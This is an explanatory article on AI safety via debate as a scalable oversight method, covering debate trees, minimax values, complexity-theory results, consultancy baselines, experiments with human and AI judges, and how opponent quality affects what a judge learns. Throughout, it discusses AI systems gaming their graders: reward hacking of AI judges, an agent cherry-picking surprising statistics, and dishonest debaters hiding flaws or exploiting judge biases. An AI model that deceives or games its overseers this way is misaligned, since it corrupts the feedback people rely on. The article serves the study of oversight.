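# Debate as a scalable oversight method: debate trees and the role of opponent quality

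## How debate is meant to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system

Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems whose work their overseers cannot reliably check. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict determines each system's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is a method of scalable oversight, the search for training methods that keep feedback accurate when the system being trained knows more or reasons better than its grader.

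### The trouble with approval

Much of a language model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. A program can grade a sum with a known answer. For most other work, the score reflects the approval of people, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or of another AI model.

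Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by what a human can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and the system learns by imitation. Other tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when they go well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. In a third group, a person cannot tell a good result from a bad one even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. Training on human approval fails for this third group. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. An AI grader has the same weakness. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post, observe that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task.

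*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then build its paper around the most surprising one. The paper could still read well, and a grader who saw nothing wrong would give it a high score, so training would reinforce this way of selecting results.

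In a debate, a second system about as capable as the first has a reason to find that trick and show it to the judge. Checking a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. The accusation may be false, so the first system gets to answer it, and the argument continues until it reaches something the judge can settle.

### The rules and one exchange

The 2018 game has five rules:

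1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs a standard for picking the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest a plain-language instruction, such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing.

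"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of deciding where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, and the judge leans his way because Bali is warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now leans towards Alaska. Bob points out that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Suppose Alice has no reply to that. She resigns, the judge names Bob the winner, and Bob gains the reward that Alice loses. Training then makes Bob's answer and his reply about the passport more likely in future, and Alice's opening less likely.

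The judge's opinion flipped twice during the debate. Because this can happen, a debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure. If Bob had not known about expedited service, Alaska would have won, and training would have rewarded the worse answer without the judge having any way to notice.

The debaters follow a single line through what Irving and colleagues picture as a tree of all possible arguments, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to her original proposal.

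The scheme depends on the 2018 paper's central claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, Irving and colleagues hope that three other things will also be true. First, in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Second, ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there. Third, the resulting systems are roughly as capable as systems trained with no safety measures, since otherwise developers would have a reason to skip the method.

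Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others, depending on who is doing the refuting. For example, a mathematician might need only one line to refute a false statement about category theory that a novice could not refute at all. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter public account of the proposal, compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury and concedes that training is not guaranteed to reach optimal play or correct statements. Human judges might also be too biased or too limited for the job.

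### A training method, and two ways to score it

The 2018 proposal uses debate to train a system, though people often imagine a tool for answering questions, in which two systems argue and a user reads the transcript. After training, Irving and colleagues write, the system can stop at the second rule and just give its answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep the first debater's opening response and discard the rest. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe the hope that a system will learn honesty through reinforcement learning because honesty wins. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish this approach from multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a problem and vote to improve the answer, with no judge who needs help supervising them.

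Researchers can therefore measure success by judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's verdict matches the truth, or by proposer accuracy, which is how often the answering system is right. Proposer accuracy is the measure that matters if only the answer is used after training.

A judge can be inaccurate and still give the proposer an incentive to answer correctly. Suppose that, after hearing a harsh critic, a judge accepts 30% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. The judge wrongly rejects most correct answers, so its accuracy is poor wherever correct answers are common. Yet a correct answer still receives six times the average reward of an incorrect one. Conversely, high judge accuracy on a set of prepared debates doesn't show which answers a system would learn to give. Most experiments up to 2024 measured judge accuracy without training any of the participants. In *On scalable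 oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe their own work of this kind as a proxy, since the theory predicts accurate supervision only once the debaters' training has converged. The theory has a similar gap, because according to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the existing literature covers how to check a system's answers but not how a system would learn the right ones.

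Debaters are usually trained through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. Irving and colleagues took the idea from systems for Go and chess. Self-play is attractive because it provides a natural curriculum. Two debaters that start out random need only beat a random opponent, and as each improves, the other's task gets harder. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, applies self-play to a modern language model. One model plays both roles under different prompts. Before each turn, it reasons in private, hidden from the judge and the other player. Every training batch mixes attempts in both roles, and all of them update the same weights. The two players therefore share all their general knowledge, though one may still be better at its role than the other.

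### Rival answers, single answers and assigned sides

In the vacation example, each debater brings its own answer. Many later experiments instead use proposer-critic debate, where the proposer gives an answer and the critic attacks or assesses it. This format suits open-ended work, where no list of candidate answers exists. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the proposer solves a mathematics problem, the critic writes a short critique, and in some runs the proposer adds a rebuttal. The judge then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's score is the fraction of votes it wins, and the critic's score is the remaining fraction, so if the proposer wins six of the eight votes, it scores 0.75 and the critic scores 0.25.

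Designs also differ in who picks the positions. Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to choose their own answers, which could be the same. They argued that this forces no one to lie, so training never directly rewards a system for defending an assigned falsehood. Experimenters have mostly assigned the positions instead, as Irving and colleagues did in their own first test, where they made one player honest and the other a liar. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement to study. It also lets experimenters conclude, if the honest player beats every liar, that honesty is the best strategy and that a system trained to play optimally would adopt it. A 2023 progress update from Anthropic describes a research agenda built on the same format, with two debaters each assigned one of two possible answers.

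Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried a compromise called open debate. One debater argues for the answer the model would have given on its own, and its opponent argues for the other answer. Proposer-critic debate is also a compromise. The proposer is free to say what it believes, but the critic is rewarded when the answer is rejected, even if the answer is right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton liken the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie. They don't consider this a failure of the method, because only the proposer's answer matters.

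### Consultancy, the comparison without an opponent

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers need to compare debate with a setup that has no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this comparison. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions, and the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They also doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge had as much argument to read per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, with one persuasive expert, one rater who cannot check the facts, and nobody to object. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

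Consultancy is probably an easy baseline for debate to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant must argue for falsehoods half the time, which lowers the judge's accuracy. A harder test is whether judges do better with a debate than when answering alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also ran open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. Judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether that choice was right or wrong, so training a system on their verdicts would reinforce its mistakes as well as its correct answers. In open debate, the same judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the model had chosen correctly and much better when it had chosen wrongly.

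### People and AI models as judges

The original proposal by Irving and colleagues uses a human judge, but reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can supply. They suggested training a model to predict the human verdict. This model could be weaker than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. A single attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens (word fragments that language models process), and Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect today's models to grade the next generation while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

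Experiments also use weaker AI models as stand-ins for people judging a superhuman system, which may not be a safe substitution. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to both kinds of judge. Debate raised human accuracy on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Both models knew most of the answers beforehand, so they had much less room to improve than the people did.

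### How good must the opponent be?

Everything so far assumes an opponent who finds the flaw and says so. Researchers disagree about how much that assumption demands.

Irving and colleagues think a debate is informative when the opponents are strong and well matched, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that both must be trying as hard as they can to win. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that debate can fail even under these conditions, because a dishonest debater can build an argument so large that nobody involved can locate the faulty step. To address this, Li and colleagues change the rules so that an honest debater with limited computing power can still win, provided the question breaks down into parts in a suitably stable way.

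Findings differ on whether the critic must improve alongside the proposer during training. The research group Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), found that a critic that stayed fixed while the proposer improved helped about as much as an optimised one, though the group calls its evidence inconclusive. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues hold that the critic must learn too, because fixed critics did no better than no critic in their preliminary runs.

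## Why one exchange between strong debaters can stand for the whole debate tree

In two-player games such as chess and Go, one game between players who always find the best move has the same result as a search through every possible game. Irving and colleagues argue that debate can share this property. If it does, a judge who could never read every argument about a question can still learn which answer the arguments support as a whole by reading one exchange between two strong debaters.

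### The value of a debate tree

A debate tree contains every debate two sides could have about a question. Each point in the tree represents everything the debaters have said so far, and each branch leaving it is a statement the next speaker could make. A leaf, where the branches end, is a finished debate, and its value is the judge's verdict. The term is older than AI debate. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) used it in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* for two players who take turns writing strings of bits for a referee, and they also defined a debate as one path from the top of the tree to a leaf.

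Here is a small tree for the vacation question. Most of its statements come from the example by Irving and colleagues, but the percentages are illustrative. Alice speaks first and wants the final number to be high, while Bob wants it to be low.

| Alice opens | Bob replies | Alice answers | Bob closes | Chance that the judge picks Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Bali is warmer | The passport won't arrive in time | Expedited service takes two weeks | 10% |
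| Alaska | Bali is warmer | The passport won't arrive in time | Bali has nicer beaches | 80% |
| Alaska | Bali is warmer | Alaska is pleasant in summer | It is February | 5% |
| Alaska | Bali is warmer | Alaska is pleasant in summer | Bali has nicer beaches | 40% |
| Bali | The passport won't arrive in time | Expedited service takes two weeks | – | 90% |
| Bali | The passport won't arrive in time | Bali has nicer beaches | – | 20% |
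| Bali | Alaska is pleasant in summer | It is February | – | 95% |
| Bali | Alaska is pleasant in summer | Bali has nicer beaches | – | 60% |

We find the value of the tree by working backwards from the leaves. If Alice opens with Alaska and then raises the passport, Bob will mention expedited service because he prefers 10% to 80%, so this stage is worth 10%. If she praises the Alaskan summer instead, he will mention February, which makes that stage worth 5%. Alice prefers 10% to 5%, so her best result after opening with Alaska is 10%.

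If Alice opens with Bali, she gets the last word and can answer the passport objection with expedited service (90%) or the summer objection with February (95%). Bob therefore raises the passport objection, which makes the Bali opening worth 90%. Her other opening is worth 10%, so she chooses Bali, and the whole tree is worth 90% to her. Game theorists call this calculation minimax because one side takes the maximum at its turns and the other takes the minimum.

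Suppose two debaters who play this well hold a single debate. Alice says Bali, Bob raises the passport, Alice mentions expedited service, and the judge picks her with 90% probability. The judge has seen only one of the tree's eight lines, but its result equals the value of the whole tree. This is because Bob would have named a worse flaw in Bali than the passport if there were one, and Alice would have said Alaska if it were a stronger answer.

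Condon and colleagues define a strategy as a smaller tree inside the debate tree, with one planned move wherever its owner speaks and every possible move wherever the opponent speaks. Alice's best strategy can end only at the leaves worth 90% and 95%, so it guarantees her at least 90%. Bob's best strategy can end only at the leaves worth 10%, 5%, 90% and 20%, so it holds her to at most 90%. The two strategies share only the 90% leaf, and the path to it is the debate that the judge reads.

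This reasoning assumes perfect play and takes the judge's opinions at the leaves as given. Strong play carries those opinions to the top of the tree, including any mistakes. If the judge refuses to believe in expedited service, the 10% in the table becomes 80%, and the 90% becomes 20%. Perfect debaters would then steer to Alaska, which is worth 80% to Alice, and the judge would end up with the worse answer.

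Irving and colleagues use Go, whose rules settle who has won, to show what strong opponents can contribute. If AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, proposes a move, only a player of about its own strength can tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show the best countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on to the end of the game, when a novice can count the score. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play once has some evidence about which is better, without being able to evaluate any of their moves.

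The debaters must also be about equally strong, because a much stronger one might tell lies that the other cannot refute. Self-play mostly solves this problem. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing a statement. A debater with this access could easily notice a deliberate lie, but might still struggle to prove to the judge that it was one.

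A debate can also be too short. If the Alaska debate stopped before Bob's closing statement, the judge would never hear about expedited service. Irving and colleagues therefore want the judge to reward a debater who successfully argues that a question cannot be settled within the limit. Suppose the question is who wins some long game, and Alice says that the 100 moves the debate allows are too few. She then has to hold out for 100 moves while Bob tries to win sooner, and her claim is justified only if she succeeds. The judge has to demand this kind of proof because the method would be useless if debaters could plead ignorance about everything.

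### Following one branch of a large argument

A decomposition tree splits a claim into subclaims, and splits these again, until each piece is simple enough for the judge to check. All the subclaims must be true for the claim above them to stand, whereas the branches of a debate tree are alternatives from which the speaker picks one.

Two debaters can settle a claim without showing the judge most of its decomposition tree. The proposer states the claim and the parts it rests on. The critic picks a part and says it is false. The proposer splits that part, the critic picks again, and they continue until they reach a part the judge can check. If the original claim is false and the splits are valid, at least one part is false at every level, so a capable critic can always pick a false one. If the claim is true and the proposer splits it honestly, the critic can only choose among true parts, and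 the final part passes the check.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting primes. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says seven. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | What Bob disputes |
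|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up, finds that 15 is not prime because it equals 3 × 5, and rules for Bob. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, for example by claiming five in the first half, but then Bob would have chosen that half. If she had said six and split the count honestly, the count for every half he could choose would have been correct.

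A range of 16 numbers takes four splits, and a range of about a million takes 20. In general, the range below 2ⁿ takes n splits, while the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 100, the judge would follow 100 splits, while that algorithm would need about a quadrillion steps. The debaters do this work instead of the judge, and Bob has to know which half is wrong at every split.

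The same halving works on a long chain of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe it for a computer program in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. One debater gives the program's state halfway through its run, and the other chooses which half to examine next. They repeat this until their disagreement is about a single step. A program that runs for a million steps needs only about twenty halvings. So a long sequential argument can become a shallow tree if one debater states the midpoint and defends whichever half the opponent attacks.

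Halving breaks down when the process involves chance. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step looked plausible while the final outcome was very unlikely. They also doubt that the method extends to every way of weighing evidence. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, which works perfectly when the considerations are simply added together but may not when they combine in a more complicated way.

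The judge may not need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it to one inference: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, and so the free functor is unique. If both debaters accept the premises, a judge who knows basic mathematics can see that the conclusion follows without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, because a statement could look logical but hide a flaw that only the other debater could notice.

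### What debate can decide in theory

Complexity theory gives a way to measure how far such a judge can reach. It sorts yes-or-no questions by the resources a computer needs to answer them:

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.
- NP contains those for which a computer can check a "yes" in polynomial time if someone supplies the right evidence. A large sudoku may be hard to solve, but a completed grid is easy to check.
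- PSPACE contains those that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

PSPACE includes everything in P and NP, and computer scientists believe it includes much more. Exact prime counting and perfect play in Go with a turn limit are both in PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time. Alone, H can answer the questions in P, which they compare to learning by imitation. If one AI system first supplies evidence x, H can confirm a "yes" answer to any question in NP, because the answer is yes exactly when some x makes H accept. This corresponds to ordinary reinforcement learning.

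With an opponent, Alice chooses x to make H accept, and Bob then chooses y to make H reject. Alice can force a win if the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) is true, meaning there exists an x such that H accepts for every y. Each further statement adds another "there exists" for Alice or "for every" for Bob. If a win for Alice counts as 1 and a loss as 0, "there exists" takes the maximum and "for every" takes the minimum, so checking the formula is the same calculation as in the vacation tree.

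If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas cover all of PSPACE. This gives the 2018 paper's theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because it relies on an established result about two-player games. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, credit that result to Chandra and colleagues and note that, under a suitable protocol, it holds even when one player moves randomly.

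The theorem is the strongest formal support for the original view, but it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge, though slow, never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real machine learning systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They infer from it that the judge's limited ability need not restrict what a system can learn from the judge's verdicts.

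Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that we can learn much about fallible judges from the analogy. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he imagines a person who reviews travel routes proposed by an AI but approves any route described with words like "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking its length. In a one-statement debate, the AI would learn to use those words. Further statements could correct the error if they explained it well enough, but the debaters would then use the extra rounds to protect the judge from manipulation, and might have none left for harder problems. Demski is also uneasy about having the judge accept claims about huge computations until the opponent disputes them. The prime-counting judge does this with every half that Bob doesn't dispute, which is safe only if Bob would have disputed a false count.

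### How little the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem allows the judge to read the whole transcript and do a long calculation on it, which would take a human judge a lot of time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how many bits of the question and transcript the judge has to read.

The main tool is cross-examination. A calculation can be written as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which turns two input bits into one output bit. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, then gives the address of one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads that address, the gate's output and its two inputs, and checks whether the output follows from the inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 13 bits for 1,024 gates.

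The debaters can also argue over the judge's own work. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if a debate can efficiently decide a problem, it can do so with a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. They also prove that this number cannot grow more slowly when every bit of the question matters. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, can consult fewer than 2ᵏ different positions across all possible debates, so covering a million positions requires reading about 20 bits.

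Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that reading around 20 bits is also enough for a million-bit question, however hard the problem. Their formula gives a slightly higher number, 23 bits, for a circuit with a million gates. For a trillion gates it gives 43, which is still tiny compared with the size of the calculation.

Condon and colleagues had found an even smaller number in 1995, under different rules. Their judge needs only a constant number of bits from the debate, however long the question is. The judge picks those bits at random, accepts a small fixed chance of error, and knows the whole question without that counting toward the total. The debaters write their statements in an error-correcting code, which spreads any cheating across so much of the text that a random sample is likely to catch it. Condon and colleagues compare the judge to a busy voter who hears a few random sound bites and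 can still tell who won.

Only the judge does less work. Alice still has to write out the full calculation, and Bob has to find the one bad gate in it. Both results assume the debaters can compute anything, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few readings would be enough if the debaters had limited computing power.

### Two rules that keep a debate short

Debates stay short only if the judge enforces certain rules. One is that a debater who fails to defend a single point loses, even after making several good ones. In competitive debating between people, debaters instead lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. That rule would overwhelm an honest critic in an AI debate, because the proposer could always add more claims. If one false claim is enough to lose the debate, the critic can attack that claim and ignore the rest.

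Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find this rule unnatural. Suppose Bob makes an emotionally powerful point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. The judge may still believe the powerful point and vote for Bob. The rule also works poorly for arguments built from many pieces of weak evidence, where any single piece could be wrong without damaging the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters in such cases state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack it only for overconfidence.

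The debaters must also commit to their claims in advance. In the prime-counting example, Alice cannot change her total from seven to six once Bob narrows the dispute to 15. In the dispute over the long proof, the debater attacking it must name the first mistake. If the other side defends that step, the attacker cannot switch to an earlier one and keep doing so until the debate runs out of time.

The only machine learning experiment in the 2018 paper shows how much this second rule can matter. Language models were too weak at the time to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed, one per turn. One player had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the dishonest player could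 choose pixels that made a 5 look like a 6.

Irving and colleagues had trained the judge on randomly chosen non-black pixels. They ran two versions of the debate. In one, the liar named a false digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two named digits. In the other, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, lie can change | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
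|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The high figures in the last column reflect the liar's handicap of having to keep to one false digit throughout each game. When the lie could change, the liar could argue for whichever wrong digit the revealed pixels had begun to suggest. Choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, but that does not explain the figures, because the liar tried all nine false digits for each image in separate games and counted as the winner if any of them worked.

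Irving and colleagues think the honest player had the advantage because an image usually contains more pixels that support the truth than pixels that support a lie. The liars who succeeded mostly claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules may have helped them by barring players from revealing black pixels. Otherwise, an honest player could have disproved an 8 by revealing a black spot where an 8 would be white. Moving second was also an advantage. In six-pixel games where the liar could change its lie, the honest player won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. One remedy is to hold each debate twice with the order reversed.

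The experiment tested strong, matched opponents under conditions about as favourable as possible. Both players searched the game tree before each move, using 10,000 simulated continuations and full access to the judge, so neither had to learn anything. The results therefore come from near-perfect play in a tiny game with evidence that nobody could fake.

Irving and colleagues also tried a game in which people could lie freely. Two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge who could not see it. Each debater could reveal one true pixel per debate. If Alice says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye, Bob has to invent another explanation for the green, perhaps a dog lying in grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs a new lie for every such detail, until they disagree about a single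 pixel and Alice reveals it. The honest player usually won these informal games, even though the organisers often limited how fast the judge could ask questions to give the liar time to think.

### Who has to find the decomposition?

Irving and colleagues discovered debate while trying to understand amplification, a training method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, an AI model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answer, which prepares it to help with harder questions. After many rounds, the model should approximate an enormous tree of people who each handle one small piece of a problem. Amplification relies on factored cognition, the idea that small, separate pieces of thinking can add up to an answer to a hard question.

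Amplification and debate both rely on a decomposition tree, and in theory both reach PSPACE. In amplification, a person or a model trained to imitate one looks for the useful subquestions, while in debate the opponent does this and is rewarded for finding the weakest part of the argument. This can make a debate much shorter. To choose the best of 1,000 vacation destinations by amplification, someone could compare them in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on for ten rounds. A debate needs only two statements, because Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if he can. The advantage disappears if amplification also trains its question-writer as an opponent.

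Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, distinguished two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis in his exchange with Demski under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In the strong version, a person who faces any question can either answer it or find a way to split it and combine the results correctly. In the weak version, a suitable tree exists, and a person who is shown any part of it can check that part. Amplification requires the strong version. Debate needs only the weak one, because the judge just has to check the parts shown, as long as the debaters are powerful enough to find the tree themselves.

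Shah argued from the weak version that an honest first speaker always wins a debate of unlimited length. The honest speaker gives the answer and the subanswers that support it. The opponent has to dispute a subanswer or concede. Each dispute moves the debate one level down a finite tree, and at the bottom the judge confirms what the honest speaker said.

Demski replied that the opponent might refuse to go down that tree. Suppose the honest player says 2 + 2 = 4 and gives supporting steps. The opponent ignores the steps and says 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 3 is one more than 2. When asked which of the honest steps is wrong, the opponent says the honest player's argument is large and must contain an error somewhere, then challenges the honest player to find the flaw in the argument for 5. The opponent can keep defending each false sum with another. Shah's argument needs a rule that makes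 each side attack the other's specific claims, which he said he had assumed. He also granted that a length limit is a problem, since the tree for some questions may be too deep for the debaters to reach the bottom in time.

Demski preferred to assume instead that for every bad argument, there is an explanation of why it is bad that the judge would accept. He proposed scoring each statement separately. A debater would gain one point for a convincing rebuttal and the debater being rebutted would lose two, so that a debater with no honest reply would concede instead of bluffing. Shah worried that if the first speaker lied, the other might stay silent for fear of giving an honest rebuttal and losing two points to a convincing but dishonest reply. Demski admitted that the benefit he had claimed for this scoring depended on strange assumptions under which debate looked doomed anyway. Shah admitted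 that Demski's starting assumption did not imply weak factored cognition, though he had first thought it did.

They ended up largely agreeing about the worst case. If every argument, honest or not, has a rebuttal that would convince the judge, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy, because nothing in the game distinguishes an honest statement from a dishonest one. Demski suspected that every claim has such a rebuttal, but that rebuttals to true claims are much harder to find. If so, honesty has an advantage only until debaters are clever enough to find a convincing reply to anything.

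## What a weak or random opponent does to the result

In the prime-counting debate, Bob exposed Alice's false total because he knew at every split which half contained the error. Four splits lead from the full range down to the number 15, so if he had chosen each half by coin toss, he would have reached that number in one debate out of 16 on average. In the rest, the judge would have checked a true statement and ruled for Alice despite her false total.

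Those 15 transcripts look just like the transcript of a debate in which Alice told the truth and a skilled Bob found nothing to attack. Their value as evidence depends on how Bob chose, which the judge can't see.

### How much a surviving claim proves

A small numerical model illustrates this. A proposer makes a claim and splits it into four subclaims. The critic picks one, the proposer splits that one into four, and they continue for five levels. A judge who never makes a mistake then checks the last piece. The full tree has 4⁵ = 1,024 last pieces. If the original claim is true, all of them are true. If it is false, exactly one subclaim is false at each level, so only one of the last pieces is false.

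A random critic has a one-in-four chance of choosing correctly at each of the five levels, so it reaches the false piece with probability 1/1,024. A critic that chooses correctly 90% of the time reaches it with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59.

Suppose the judge initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. In this model, true claims always survive. If a false claim survives with probability s, then by Bayes' rule, the judge's probability that a surviving claim is true is 1/(1 + s).

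| Critic's choice at each level | Chance of exposing a false claim | Belief in a claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.001 | 0.5002 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Right 98% of the time | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 |

A judge learns almost nothing when a random critic loses. If the critic wins, however, its skill doesn't matter. Only a false claim can fail in this setup, so even a random critic that happens to pick the false piece has shown that the claim is false.

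Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI, made a similar point about real debates in a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP. She said a win is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. A transcript need not convince the judge by itself, she added, because its force comes from assuming that unchallenged claims were correct. In the model, the critic leaves three subclaims unchallenged at each of five levels, and those 15 subclaims cover 1,023 pieces that the judge never reads.

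A critic's small errors also compound as the tree gets deeper. Counting primes up to about a million takes 20 splits, and a critic that is right 90% of the time at each split would expose only 12% of false totals. To expose 90% of them, it would have to be right 99.5% of the time at each split.

Many random critics could catch a lie about as often as one good critic, but they would save the judge almost no work. About 1,000 independent random critiques of the same false claim would catch the lie 62% of the time, slightly more often than a single critic that is right 90% of the time at each level. But the judge would have to check 1,000 pieces, and reading all 1,024 would find the false one with certainty.

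Condon and colleagues proved that debates with a random player still decide every problem in PSPACE, which seems to contradict all this. Their definition requires a false claim to fail at least two-thirds of the time against the random player, whatever the strong player does.

The format of the debate explains this. The proof builds on earlier work on interactive proofs, where the strong player has to express claims as polynomials. Two different cubic polynomials, for example, agree at no more than three points. If the strong player states the wrong cubic and the random player picks one of 1,009 points, the probability of exposing the error is at least 99.7%. The error can be found at nearly every point, whereas in the four-way tree it was in only one branch. Random challenges therefore work well for claims that can be expressed as polynomials, such as claims about the output of a computation,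 but nobody knows how to express a claim like "this research plan is sound" that way.

### What a flawed critic can still teach

Barnes told Filan that a single debate between untrained systems gives no particular reason to believe the answer. The hope is that rewarding wins for long enough produces a model that answers correctly. A reward can therefore be useful for training even when no single verdict deserves much trust.

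Let a be the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers, and b the rate at which the judge accepts false ones. If a proposer can give either kind, its average reward is a for correct answers and b for false ones, so honesty earns a higher reward whenever a is greater than b. The acceptance gap is a − b. The harsh judge in the first section, who accepted 30% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, had an acceptance gap of 25 percentage points. In the tree model, the gap equals the critic's chance of exposing a false claim, which is 59 percentage points for the critic that is right 90% of the time and 0.1 points for the random critic.

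So even a random critic rewards honesty in principle, but in practice almost anything could outweigh an advantage of a tenth of a point. For example, if the judge accepts false answers one percentage point more often because they tend to sound more confident, lying earns more reward than honesty.

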